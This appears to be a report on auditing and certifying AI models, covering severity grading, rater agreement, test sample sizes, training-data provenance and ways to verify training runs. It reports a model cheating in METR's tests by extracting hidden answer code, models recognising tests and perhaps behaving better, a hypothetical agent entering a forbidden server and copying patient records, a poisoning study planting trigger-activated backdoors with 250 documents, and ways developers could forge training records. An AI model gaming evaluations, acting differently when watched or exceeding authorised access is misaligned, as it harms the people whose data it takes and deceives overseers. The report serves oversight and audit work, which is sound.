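AI certifiers should grade severity before probability, as aviation does, because this order stops a developer from offsetting a terrible outcome with an optimistic guess about its probability. They can't yet copy aviation's numerical limits. Aircraft engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that it happens less than once in a billion hours. They instead calculate the probability from the known failure rates of parts and from how the parts depend on each other. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a language model, and language models, unlike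 metal bolts, face attackers who search for requests that make them fail. The method can also fail in aviation. Boeing classed a fault in the 737 MAX's flight-control software below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly.

The table below compares what the scales for individual failures or test results include.

| Scale | Extent of harm | Likelihood | Ease of exploitation | Number exposed | Reversibility |
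|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 base score | For data and systems | No | Yes | No | Partly, for loss of service |
| OWASP AIVSS | Through CVSS | Partly, by whether attacks exist | Through CVSS | No | No |
| MLCommons AILuminate | By type of hazard | Share of bad answers in a test | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's draft CJS | By what the attacker gains | Partly, by how easy the jailbreak is to find | Yes | No | No |
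| 0DIN's score | By danger of the output | No | No | Models and vendors, not victims | No |
| Aviation classes | Yes | Yes | No attacker assumed | Partly, people aboard | No |

None of them grades reversibility separately. This is a serious omission for AI agents, since the same agent might draft an email for a person to correct or send one that nobody can take back.

### How often experienced raters disagree

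A scale can cover everything important and still give different results when different people use it. The best evidence comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four of eight common security problems.

Raters disagreed about stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants harmful code in a web page and the code runs whenever someone visits. The official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58 per cent of raters did. Raters also had to judge "Scope", which is whether the damage spreads beyond the part of the system that has the flaw. They split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers compared this judgement, and agreement never exceeded 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

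Such disagreements can change the grade. Suppose the planted code does limited damage to confidentiality and integrity. A rater who marks user interaction as required and scope as unchanged gets a CVSS 3.1 score of 5.4 ("Medium"), while one who makes the opposite choice on both gets 7.2 ("High").

Nine months later, 59 of the participants each rescored two of the same problems. Sixty-eight per cent of them changed at least one severity rating, and about 43 per cent of all the repeated ratings changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Raters who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, though about 30 per cent of participants had never read them. One participant admitted choosing an arbitrary answer to force the score down to "Low", which suggests that some raters decide on the grade first and fill in the judgements afterwards.

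Wunder and colleagues chose judgements that experts found troublesome, so their figures probably exaggerate disagreement across CVSS as a whole. But in Holm and Afridi's 2015 study, which used randomly selected flaws, 38 per cent of ratings still put a flaw in a different severity band from the official American database. CVSS 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate judgements about the system under attack and the systems beyond it, so a standards body can fix a question once research has shown that it confuses raters.

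### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters each grade the same 100 invented findings and sort them into blocking and not blocking. Each calls 40 of them blocking, and they agree on 70:

| | Rater B: blocking | Rater B: not blocking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: blocking | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Rater A: not blocking | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Seventy per cent sounds respectable, but two people who sorted the findings at random in these proportions would also agree quite often. Both would say "blocking" 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4) and "not blocking" 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), for a total of 52 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the raters covered:

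κ = (0.70 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When Wunder and colleagues sorted their participants' written comments into categories, they treated a kappa above 0.4 as moderate agreement and above 0.75 as substantial. The kappa for these raters is below 0.4. Of the 55 findings that at least one of them called blocking, they agreed on only 25.

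Kappa can't replace the full table, especially when blocking findings are rare. If each rater called only 5 of the 100 findings blocking and they agreed on 92, kappa would be about 0.16. They would have agreed that 91 findings were not blocking and that just one was.

A certifier should require at least two raters who work separately and don't know what grade the developer wants. Before the audit, the raters should grade the same set of old findings, and the certifier should publish a table of their grades along with kappa. The certifier could require a kappa of at least 0.75 for blocking decisions, and rewrite the rules or retrain the raters if agreement is lower. That number is a convention, but any published minimum would be better than assuming that experts agree. The rules should include worked examples for each grade. During the audit, a third rater should settle disagreements, and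 the report should show the original grades.

The certifier also needs a rule for missing information. When a company announces a software flaw but provides no details, the American database gives it the maximum score of 10.0, according to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*. A similar rule for Model A would remove a developer's reason to withhold bad news. If the developer refused to say how many customers used a faulty feature, for example, the raters would assume that all of them did. Anthropic's rule that raters may raise a grade but not lower it partly protects against pressure from developers, but it also prevents raters from correcting a grade that is too high. A better rule would let raters lower a grade when they have new evidence and publish their reasons.

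### Ten runs are not many

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong about likelihood because the test was too small. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a range, a simulated company network that a model attacks from start to finish. Two of its results were 3 completed runs out of 10 and 6 out of 10. The second completion rate is twice the first, but their 95 per cent Wilson intervals, a standard measure of the uncertainty in a proportion, overlap widely, at about 11 to 60 per cent and 31 to 83 per cent.

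If both true success rates were 45 per cent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, testers would need roughly 42 runs for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. That may be expensive when one run takes hours, so auditors will often have to grade findings from too few runs. For a dangerous ability, they should then use the upper end of the interval, because the developer can pay for more runs to narrow it.

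More runs on the same cyber range reduce uncertainty about how reliably a model can attack that network, but not about how it would do against a network with different defences.

### Deciding beforehand what counts as success

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, in this case the length of task that it completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same harness. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

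| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though all three came from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Leaving out the suspect attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

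The best rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim being tested. A customer who wants to know whether a model can do honest work should count cheating as failure. An auditor testing hacking ability shouldn't simply do the same, since breaking into the scoring system is itself hacking. The auditor could count cheating as failure in the main score and record each successful exploit as a separate finding. The auditor has to choose the rule before seeing the scores. Otherwise a developer could argue for 270 hours when selling the model and 11.3 hours when defending its safety. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, even if they adapt the prompts to each one.

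METR adds that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. The rules should therefore include the exact instructions that tell the model what it may not do.

### When the model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would for an ordinary customer. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested. Neither observation proves that the model changed its behaviour as a result, but even a small change could seriously distort a severity grade.

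Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but in only 1 per cent of tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the auditor's tests, the auditor will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10). After 1,000 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 1.9 to 4.0 per cent, which excludes the 10 per cent rate in ordinary tasks. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around the misleading figure.

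Auditors can read the model's reasoning and report separate results for runs with and without signs that it suspected a test. This helps, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and the tests that look most artificial may also differ in other ways. If the developer provides records of real use, auditors can make a stronger check by comparing the tests with them. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and that METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result should therefore lower the grade of an old finding only if the auditor has some evidence that the model didn't recognise the new test.

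### Grading one finding on Model A

Suppose an auditor simulates a job in which a clinic hires a security firm, and the firm uses Model A as an agent to look for weaknesses in the clinic's network. The instructions list the computers the agent may examine. In the simulation, the agent sometimes guesses the password of a second clinic's server, which is not on the list, and copies patient records from it.

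Before the test, the auditor wrote that logging in to a forbidden computer counts as an attack and that scanning one counts as a lesser finding. The agent logged in during 4 of 50 runs and only scanned during 2 others, so the auditor counts 4 attacks, or 8 per cent. In 20 of the runs, the agent's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and it attacked in none of them. It attacked in 4 of the other 30 runs, or about 13 per cent, with an interval of roughly 5 to 30 per cent. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, but the auditor's rule is to use the higher rate.

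Two raters then grade the finding separately:

| Judgement | Evidence | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of harm | The agent copied confidential medical records | Severe | Moderate, because it copied only a few |
| Likelihood | 4 attacks in 30 runs without signs of suspicion | High | High |
| Ease of exploitation | The harm needs no attacker | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Number exposed | Customers run about 1,000 such jobs a month | High | High |
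| Reversibility | Nobody can reliably recall copied records | Irreversible | Irreversible |

Under the certifier's hypothetical rule, a finding blocks the certificate if raters expect it to cause severe, irreversible harm more than once a year across all customers. Rater A therefore grades the finding as blocking. Rater B grades it one step lower, as serious, which would give the developer a deadline but still allow a certificate. A third rater consults the worked examples, in which any unauthorised copying of medical records counts as severe, and grades the finding as blocking.

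The uncertainty about the rate doesn't affect this grade. If real jobs resemble the simulation, 1,000 jobs a month would produce about 50 attacks at the bottom of the interval and 300 at the top, both far above the limit. The auditor would need more runs only if the developer claimed to have made such attacks extremely rare.

A CVSS score would describe the weakness of the second clinic's server and miss the point that Model A had no permission to touch it. The finding also leaves the model's capability level unchanged, since guessing a weak password takes little skill. The entry in the audit report could read:

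> The auditor graded this finding as blocking. During authorised security work, version 2.1 of Model A entered a forbidden computer and copied medical records in 4 of 50 simulated jobs. All four were among the 30 jobs in which it showed no sign of suspecting a test, a rate of 13 per cent (95 per cent interval 5 to 30). Two raters disagreed on the extent of harm, so a third settled the grade using the published examples. The auditor had no records of real jobs to check this rate against.

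## Keeping a record of the training data

The blocking finding on the invented Model A doesn't explain why the model enters computers that are not on its list. Perhaps it learned to do this from thousands of hacking walkthroughs in which nobody stops at the edge of a permitted network. The developer can't test that idea or show the evidence to an auditor unless it knows what the model was trained on. It needs a record of provenance, meaning the origin, rights and processing history of each piece of training data.

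### What the record is for

Much of the public demand for records of training data comes from people whose work or personal details may be in the data. An illustrator may want to know whether a developer copied her drawings, and a patient may want to know whether a model was trained on a leaked medical file.

Auditors need the same records to assess safety. If Model A knew a suspicious amount about growing a dangerous virus, the auditor could look up which documents covered the subject and whether the developer's filter for such material was running at the time. If somebody had posted solutions to the forty simulated networks online, the auditor could check whether the developer collected that page before training. Attackers may also plant documents in the data, and a model can pick up habits from text that another model wrote. Research published in 2025 suggests that both problems are very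 hard to catch by reading the data.

### 250 planted documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would have to control some percentage of a model's training data, which becomes impractical as the data grow. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

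The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the finished model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this using perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success.

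The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. The researchers saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

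The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance. More complex behaviour, such as an agent that attacks only in certain situations, might need more poisoned documents. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, with a trigger that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The study is therefore good evidence that a larger training set doesn't make the poisoned documents less effective, but weak evidence that they could do lasting harm to a frontier model.

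An auditor is unlikely to find planted documents by sampling. Suppose Model A learned from 10 billion documents, of which 250 were poisoned. An auditor who read a million of them at random would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any of the poisoned ones. A record becomes useful once there is another reason to suspect poisoning. If a tester found the trigger by chance, the auditor could search for the documents that contained it, notice that they all came from three websites, and look up everything else the developer took from those sites. Searching for the trigger may not always work. Souly and colleagues cite a method that teaches a model its response to a prompt when neither appears in the training data. The source and date of the documents may then be the only clues.

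### Habits that pass between models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. One reason to record which model wrote the data is subliminal learning, an effect reported by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes expresses a fondness for cats too, and may start an answer with "Purrfect!" In one of the original tests, which used owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of answers, up from about 12 per cent.

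Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. Another group later found it in one of Google's small Gemma models. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models, so the record should name the model that wrote each synthetic document and the base model it came from.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect is less of a concern for developers that train the whole model. The paper concentrates on downloadable models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on OpenAI's own models are harder to explain. Until researchers agree on the cause, a developer should also record its fine-tuning method, which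 takes almost no effort.

### One forum post on its way into Model A

Suppose a hospital technician explains on a public forum how to reset a network switch, and includes the factory password. The table traces the post from the forum to Model A.

| Step | What happens to the post | What the developer should record |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A crawler, a program that collects web pages, downloads it | Web address, date, crawler's name, and the site's rules for crawlers that day |
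| Rights check | Staff or software look at the forum's terms | Licence or other legal basis, and any opt-out |
| Extraction | Software strips out menus and adverts | Software version, and the text before and after |
| Filters | The post narrowly passes a filter for hacking material | Version of each filter, the post's score and the pass mark |
| Removal of duplicates | Three other sites have copied the post, and the developer keeps one version | Addresses of all four copies, and which one it kept |
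| Synthetic rewriting | A model turns the post into a question and answer | Model, base model, instructions, and a link to the original |
| Mixing | Forum text gets a weight of two, so the model sees each post about twice | Every mixture weight, and when it changed |
| Batching | Software splits the text into tokens and groups it with other documents for one training step | Number of each batch that contained the post, and the nearest checkpoints |

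If the technician asks the developer to remove the post and the developer deletes only the copy it kept, the next crawl may bring back one of the other three. The link to the rewritten version is needed because that version may share few exact words with the original, so a text search would miss it. The batch number lets an auditor compare the checkpoints just before and just after the model was trained on the post, although a single document will rarely have a visible effect.

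The developer should also log what it rejected and why. Otherwise an auditor can't tell a filter that found nothing from one that never ran. Examples written by contractors for later training need the same treatment as web pages, because an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, as Souly and colleagues point out.

### Making later changes visible

A developer could quietly delete an embarrassing source from an ordinary database. Cryptographic hashes make such changes detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and the slightest change to the file gives a completely different code. Under the common SHA-256 method, the word "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

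A hash tree combines many hashes into one. For four records, it works like this:

- The developer hashes each record to get h1, h2, h3 and h4.
- It joins h1 to h2 and hashes the result to get h12, then does the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
- It joins h12 to h34 and hashes the result to get a single code, called the root.

If someone edits record 3, h3 changes, and so do h34 and the root. The developer has to give the root to an outsider, such as the certifier, as soon as it finishes the tree, because otherwise it could edit a record and rebuild the tree.

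The tree also lets the developer reveal one record without revealing the others. To show that record 3 was in the tree, the developer gives the auditor record 3, h4 and h12. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with h4 and then with h12, and checks that the answer matches the root. For 10 billion records, the developer would supply only 34 hashes, about a kilobyte in total.

The developer can digitally sign the root, or a manifest (a list of files with their hashes), so that others can verify who issued it. If the developer originally recorded a false licence, the tree would preserve it, so neither the tree nor the signature guarantees that the contents are true.

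### Unreliable licences and partial formats

Datasets are commonly listed with the wrong licence, often without any intent to deceive. Developers train partly on datasets that other people have compiled, and *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the sources and licences of 1,858 of them, drawn from 44 widely used collections of fine-tuning data. Legal and AI experts helped to annotate them. The audit reported licence omission rates above 70 per cent and error rates above 50 per cent on popular hosting sites. A developer that copied the licence field from such a site into its own record would also copy the mistakes. These rates may not apply to other kinds of data, and most web pages carry no explicit licence.

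Several documentation formats already exist, and each would cover part of what the auditor of Model A needs. In a datasheet, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, a dataset's creators answer standard questions, such as why they made the dataset, how they collected it and what it should be used for. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standard fields for a dataset's source, history and permitted uses, so that buyers can compare suppliers. Both formats describe a dataset as a whole, so neither would show which batch contained the technician's post.

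An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and programs in a product. SPDX and CycloneDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have versions for AI. They would help an auditor find every product that depends on a dataset later found to be poisoned, but they don't normally record the order of training. A signed model file lets a customer check who released a model and whether anyone has altered it since, but it contains no evidence about the data unless the developer also signs the data record. Model A's developer could use all four formats, but would still need its own log to connect them.

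### What Europe and California ask developers to publish

The EU AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the template is mandatory, including for open-source models. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and companies get the same extra time to comply for older models as they do under the Act's other requirements.

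California's AB 2013 has required a similar document since 1 January 2026. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones, and lists twelve topics the document must cover. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from a court ruling. According to the National Law Review, the law counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training, so a developer can't describe only the initial training.

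| What the auditor of Model A wants to know | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Which websites did the data come from? | The top 10 per cent of domains, ranked by amount of content | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| When did the developer collect the data? | Period of crawling and latest date of collection | Period of collection and date of first use |
| Did it have the right to use them? | Whether it licensed any data, and how it respected opt-outs | Whether it bought or licensed data, and whether any are protected |
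| What did it filter out? | General description of measures against illegal content | Whether it cleaned the data, and why |
| Which models wrote synthetic data? | Names of models on the market, and information about others | Only whether it used synthetic data |
| How much came from each source? | One of three very broad size ranges for each type of data | Number of data points, in general ranges |
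| Was a particular document included? | No | No |
| When in the run did the model see it? | No | No |

The European form leaves large gaps. A developer that used 11 trillion tokens of text ticks the same box as one that used 50 trillion. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of that type. For data licensed from rightsholders, they state only that they have such agreements and whether these cover text, images or something else. An attacker's 250 documents could easily sit on a website too small for the list of domains. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used an unlisted site, but doesn't require it.

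These omissions are mostly deliberate. The European Commission wanted a summary that the public could understand and that would protect trade secrets. The AI Office will not check whether individual works were used. The illustrator may learn enough from the summary to ask better questions, but an auditor should treat it as another claim to check against the full record.

### How far developers have complied

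*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026, seven months after the European duty began, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no training data summaries. Of the five summaries the researchers could find and assess, four passed, and most of the good ones came from small open-source teams.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, gave the count for early August. The lab complained that most companies named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The archive changes with each release, so nobody could work out which pages were in the training data. Companies are asked for domain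 names in the template, but none had listed the sites it crawled. Some wording was also evasive. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since grown to cover 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that appear to need one. It grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The French developer Pleias got A+ for both on two small models, while OpenAI got C+ and D+ for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers found nothing published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that often cheated in METR's tests. The grades reflect AIAL's reading of the law, and the AI Office may be more lenient.

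In late August, the AI Office sent legally binding requests for information to more than 30 companies that had published nothing and had stayed out of its informal talks on compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI have posted training data disclosures in California, and xAI has also sued the state. OpenAI's disclosure lists only broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, and information from users, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). California's disclosure law, AB 2013, contains no penalty of its own. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* explains that the attorney general would have to enforce it through the state's general law on unfair competition.

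### Trade secrets, lawsuits and cost

xAI argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak against its will, which would violate the First Amendment, and that revealing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property. It counts the sources and sizes of its datasets and its cleaning methods as secrets. In a press report reposted by SoylentNews, the company speculates that if OpenAI learned of an important dataset that only xAI had, it would almost certainly go and get it.

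In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Mondaq, he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too general. He also thought customers could use the information, for instance to judge whether a model had been trained on enough medical data. xAI appealed, and at a hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. But Popular AI reports that one of them asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had not published a decision as of 28 November, and the law remains in force.

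Protecting trade secrets is some reason not to publish the record. The choice of data sources and how heavily each is weighted probably affect how good a model is, and rivals would read the record closely. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the record from an auditor who works on the developer's premises and can't take copies away.

Lawsuits may be the stronger reason for secrecy. Blankvoort and colleagues say developers became less open partly to avoid liability, which can depend heavily on where a file came from. In a case against Anthropic, a judge ruled in June 2025 that fair use, an exception to copyright, covered training on books and scanning printed books the company had bought, but he did not excuse copies downloaded from pirate websites. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), Anthropic settled the claims over those copies for $1.5 billion,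 or about $3,000 per work before fees. A record of where each book came from could therefore cost a developer a lot of money if it names a pirate website, or save it a lot if it shows the book was bought.

The wider law is unsettled. Meta won a similar case in 2025 because the authors suing it had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In September 2026, an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on 2,243 of a competitor's case summaries. The Rio Times reports that the court distinguished that tool from models that write new text. OpenAI has asked a New York court to rule that its own training was fair use. Given this uncertainty, a cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to write down as little as possible. A certifier can discourage this by counting a missing record against the developer.

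For new data, cost is the least convincing of the three objections. The SHA-256 hashes of 10 billion documents would take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. A kilobyte of notes on each document would add 10 terabytes, a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models. Blankvoort and colleagues argue that if small teams can document their data, rich companies can too. But a team that chose its sources with openness in mind may have had less to sort out.

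Checking licences by hand and reconstructing the history of old data cost far more. Staff may have left, websites may have closed, and the developer may not have saved the filter settings. The European Commission lets developers of models released before August 2025 leave out information they can't reasonably recover, as long as they state and justify the gap. The same rule would suit a certificate for Model A. The developer could explain what it can't reconstruct from the first run. Before training the next version, it could start a full record and lodge the root with the certifier.

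## Checking a developer's claims about training data

Once the developer of Model A has filed the root of its data record with the certifier, it can't change the record without leaving evidence. The auditor still has to find out whether the record was true to begin with, because a developer could keep careful records of harmless web pages while training the model on something else.

### Three different claims

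A developer may claim that it trained on certain data, such as 50,000 examples of an agent stopping at the edge of a permitted network. It may claim that it did not train on certain data, such as a web page with solutions to the forty simulated networks. Or it may claim that a particular training run produced the model on sale.

A claim that the developer did not use certain data is the hardest of these to establish. To support a claim of use, the developer can produce the examples and evidence that the run processed them. A claim of non-use covers everything the model learned from, including whatever the developer left out of the record. If the auditor searches the record for the solutions page and doesn't find it, the developer may still have trained on the page in an undeclared session, on a paraphrase of it, or on synthetic text from another model trained on the page. The auditor therefore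 has to show that the recorded run produced the model on sale, and that nothing else contributed.

Signatures solve a small part of this problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers sign statements about a model's data, code, settings and hardware, and tie them to the hash of the model file. The statements could still be false, so the auditor also needs evidence from the training itself.

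### How a training transcript works

A training transcript is a record of data order, settings and checkpoints from which an auditor can repeat parts of a run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe how to check one:

1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a short random number, and hashes the result. This gives a seed, which determines both the model's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the documents.
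2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. The developer gives the auditor the documents, code, settings and checkpoints.
4. The auditor recalculates the seed and checks the starting parameters and the document order against it.
5. The auditor samples about 1 per cent of the documents in each segment and tests whether the next checkpoint has memorised them.
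6. The auditor measures how far the parameters moved in each segment and looks for unusual jumps.
7. The auditor repeats the training for suspicious segments and a few random ones, then compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

The seed makes it hard to invent a false training history for a finished model. Changing one letter of one document completely changes the order of the training data, so a developer can't swap in a harmless dataset and keep checkpoints that fit the old order. The developer also can't choose a supposedly random starting point that is close to the finished model.

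The memorisation test works because a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it hasn't seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the researchers define memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average loss on documents held out of training − loss on d

In an honest run, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d and then slowly fades. The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model they trained for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in the Pythia models, whose developers published the checkpoints and exact data order. The largest Pythia model they tested had a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The pattern was clearer in larger models, though it seemed weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the parameters less.

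Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat in four ways:

| What a dishonest developer does | What the auditor would notice |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another, to hide the data used before the join | The parameters jump at the join, and the next checkpoint has no memory of the earlier documents |
| Invents checkpoints between two real ones, to smooth over the jump | The invented checkpoints haven't memorised the documents that supposedly produced them |
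| Leaves out some documents it claims to have used | Too few of the sampled documents show a jump in memorisation, even when only 5 per cent are missing |
| Adds documents it doesn't declare | Nothing in the memorisation test, but large additions move the parameters unusually far, and repeating the segment gives a different result |

Undeclared additions are the biggest weakness, because the auditor can't test for memorisation of a document it hasn't been given. In the experiments, a single segment containing 5 per cent undeclared computer code was still detectable, but a modest addition to a few segments would not be. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. The 250 poisoned documents in the study by Souly and colleagues would be far too few to notice. A developer might also escape detection if it made small direct edits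 to the parameters, or misreported its settings to disguise a large change.

The seed also requires the developer to have the whole dataset before training on it, so the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own training material as it goes. An auditor might still repeat logged parts of that stage, but without the protection against invented histories. This is a serious gap for Model A, because an agent rewarded for successful break-ins during that stage could easily learn to enter forbidden computers.

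### The scheme that came before

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) had already proposed repeating segments of training, but as a way for a company to prove that it had trained a model, so that a thief with a copy of the parameters couldn't claim the model as its own. The thief would fail if forging the training history took more work than training the model honestly.

Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that required less computation. The forger could start from parameters close to the stolen model's, or make small changes to the training documents so that each update moved the parameters in a chosen direction. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) then examined forgeries that pass verification despite containing invalid updates, which can happen because the verifier repeats only some of the updates to save money.

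Choi and colleagues designed the seed partly to block these attacks, and say that their method deals with all the practical ones published by 2023. But they do not prove that it is secure, and they call it an opening proposal. Researchers quickly broke its predecessor, so a certifier should pay independent teams to attack any such method before relying on it.

### What it costs to repeat part of a run

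Suppose Model A's transcript has 1,000 segments, and the developer falsified 10 of them in a way that tests that take little compute would miss. The auditor repeats 50 segments chosen at random. The chance of missing any given falsified segment is 95 per cent, so the chance of missing all ten is roughly 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent, which leaves about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one.

To have a 95 per cent chance, the auditor must repeat enough segments, n, to satisfy:

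(1 − n/1,000)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

This gives an n of about 260. If the developer had falsified only one segment, the auditor would need to repeat 950.

The loss tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original run. The auditor measures loss on four samples, each equal to 1 per cent of the data, which takes about a third as much computation as training on them (4 × 1% ÷ 3). Repeating 50 segments of the run adds 5 per cent, and repeating 260 adds 26 per cent. If the hypothetical run cost $100 million, those repeats would cost $5 million and $26 million, whereas an AAL-2 audit starts at about $1 million.

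Choi and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the auditor's share of the work. The auditor picks a segment of the training run, and the developer repeats it on its own computers, saving checkpoints much closer together. The auditor then checks a few of the shorter segments between these checkpoints. The developer could also send the certifier a hash of each checkpoint as soon as the checkpoint is saved. The developer would then have to plan any forgery before or during the run, when it might not yet know what it will want to hide.

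Repeating a segment of training won't reproduce the saved checkpoint exactly, even if the developer reported the segment honestly, because small differences in how the hardware does the arithmetic add up over many steps. The auditor measures the distance between the repeated and saved checkpoints and divides it by the average distance the two moved from the start of the segment. If both moved about 100 units and ended up 2 apart, the error is 0.02. An auditor who sets the limit on this error too low will reject honest developers, while one who sets it too high may miss small undeclared changes. To see how much variation is normal, the auditor can repeat the same honestly reported segment several times.

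The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's. For a frontier model, that would probably mean using the developer's own data centre or one that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers the second option and notes that the operator would have to hand over the entire transcript. It also discusses chips that occasionally save and sign a snapshot of their memory, so the auditor could compare the transcript with evidence from the machines. In June 2025, the paper estimated that this method was one to five years away.

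### A log written during training

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check the training run as it happens, which avoids repeating large segments afterwards. Their software records each update in a signed log, with a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the parameters before and after. It immediately repeats a random 1 per cent of updates. An outsider can later check the log and ask whether a given text appears in it.

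Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest model, it increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or substituted in the amounts that earlier research suggests an attacker would need. Liu and Sharma also report that the memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues did not reliably detect added data.

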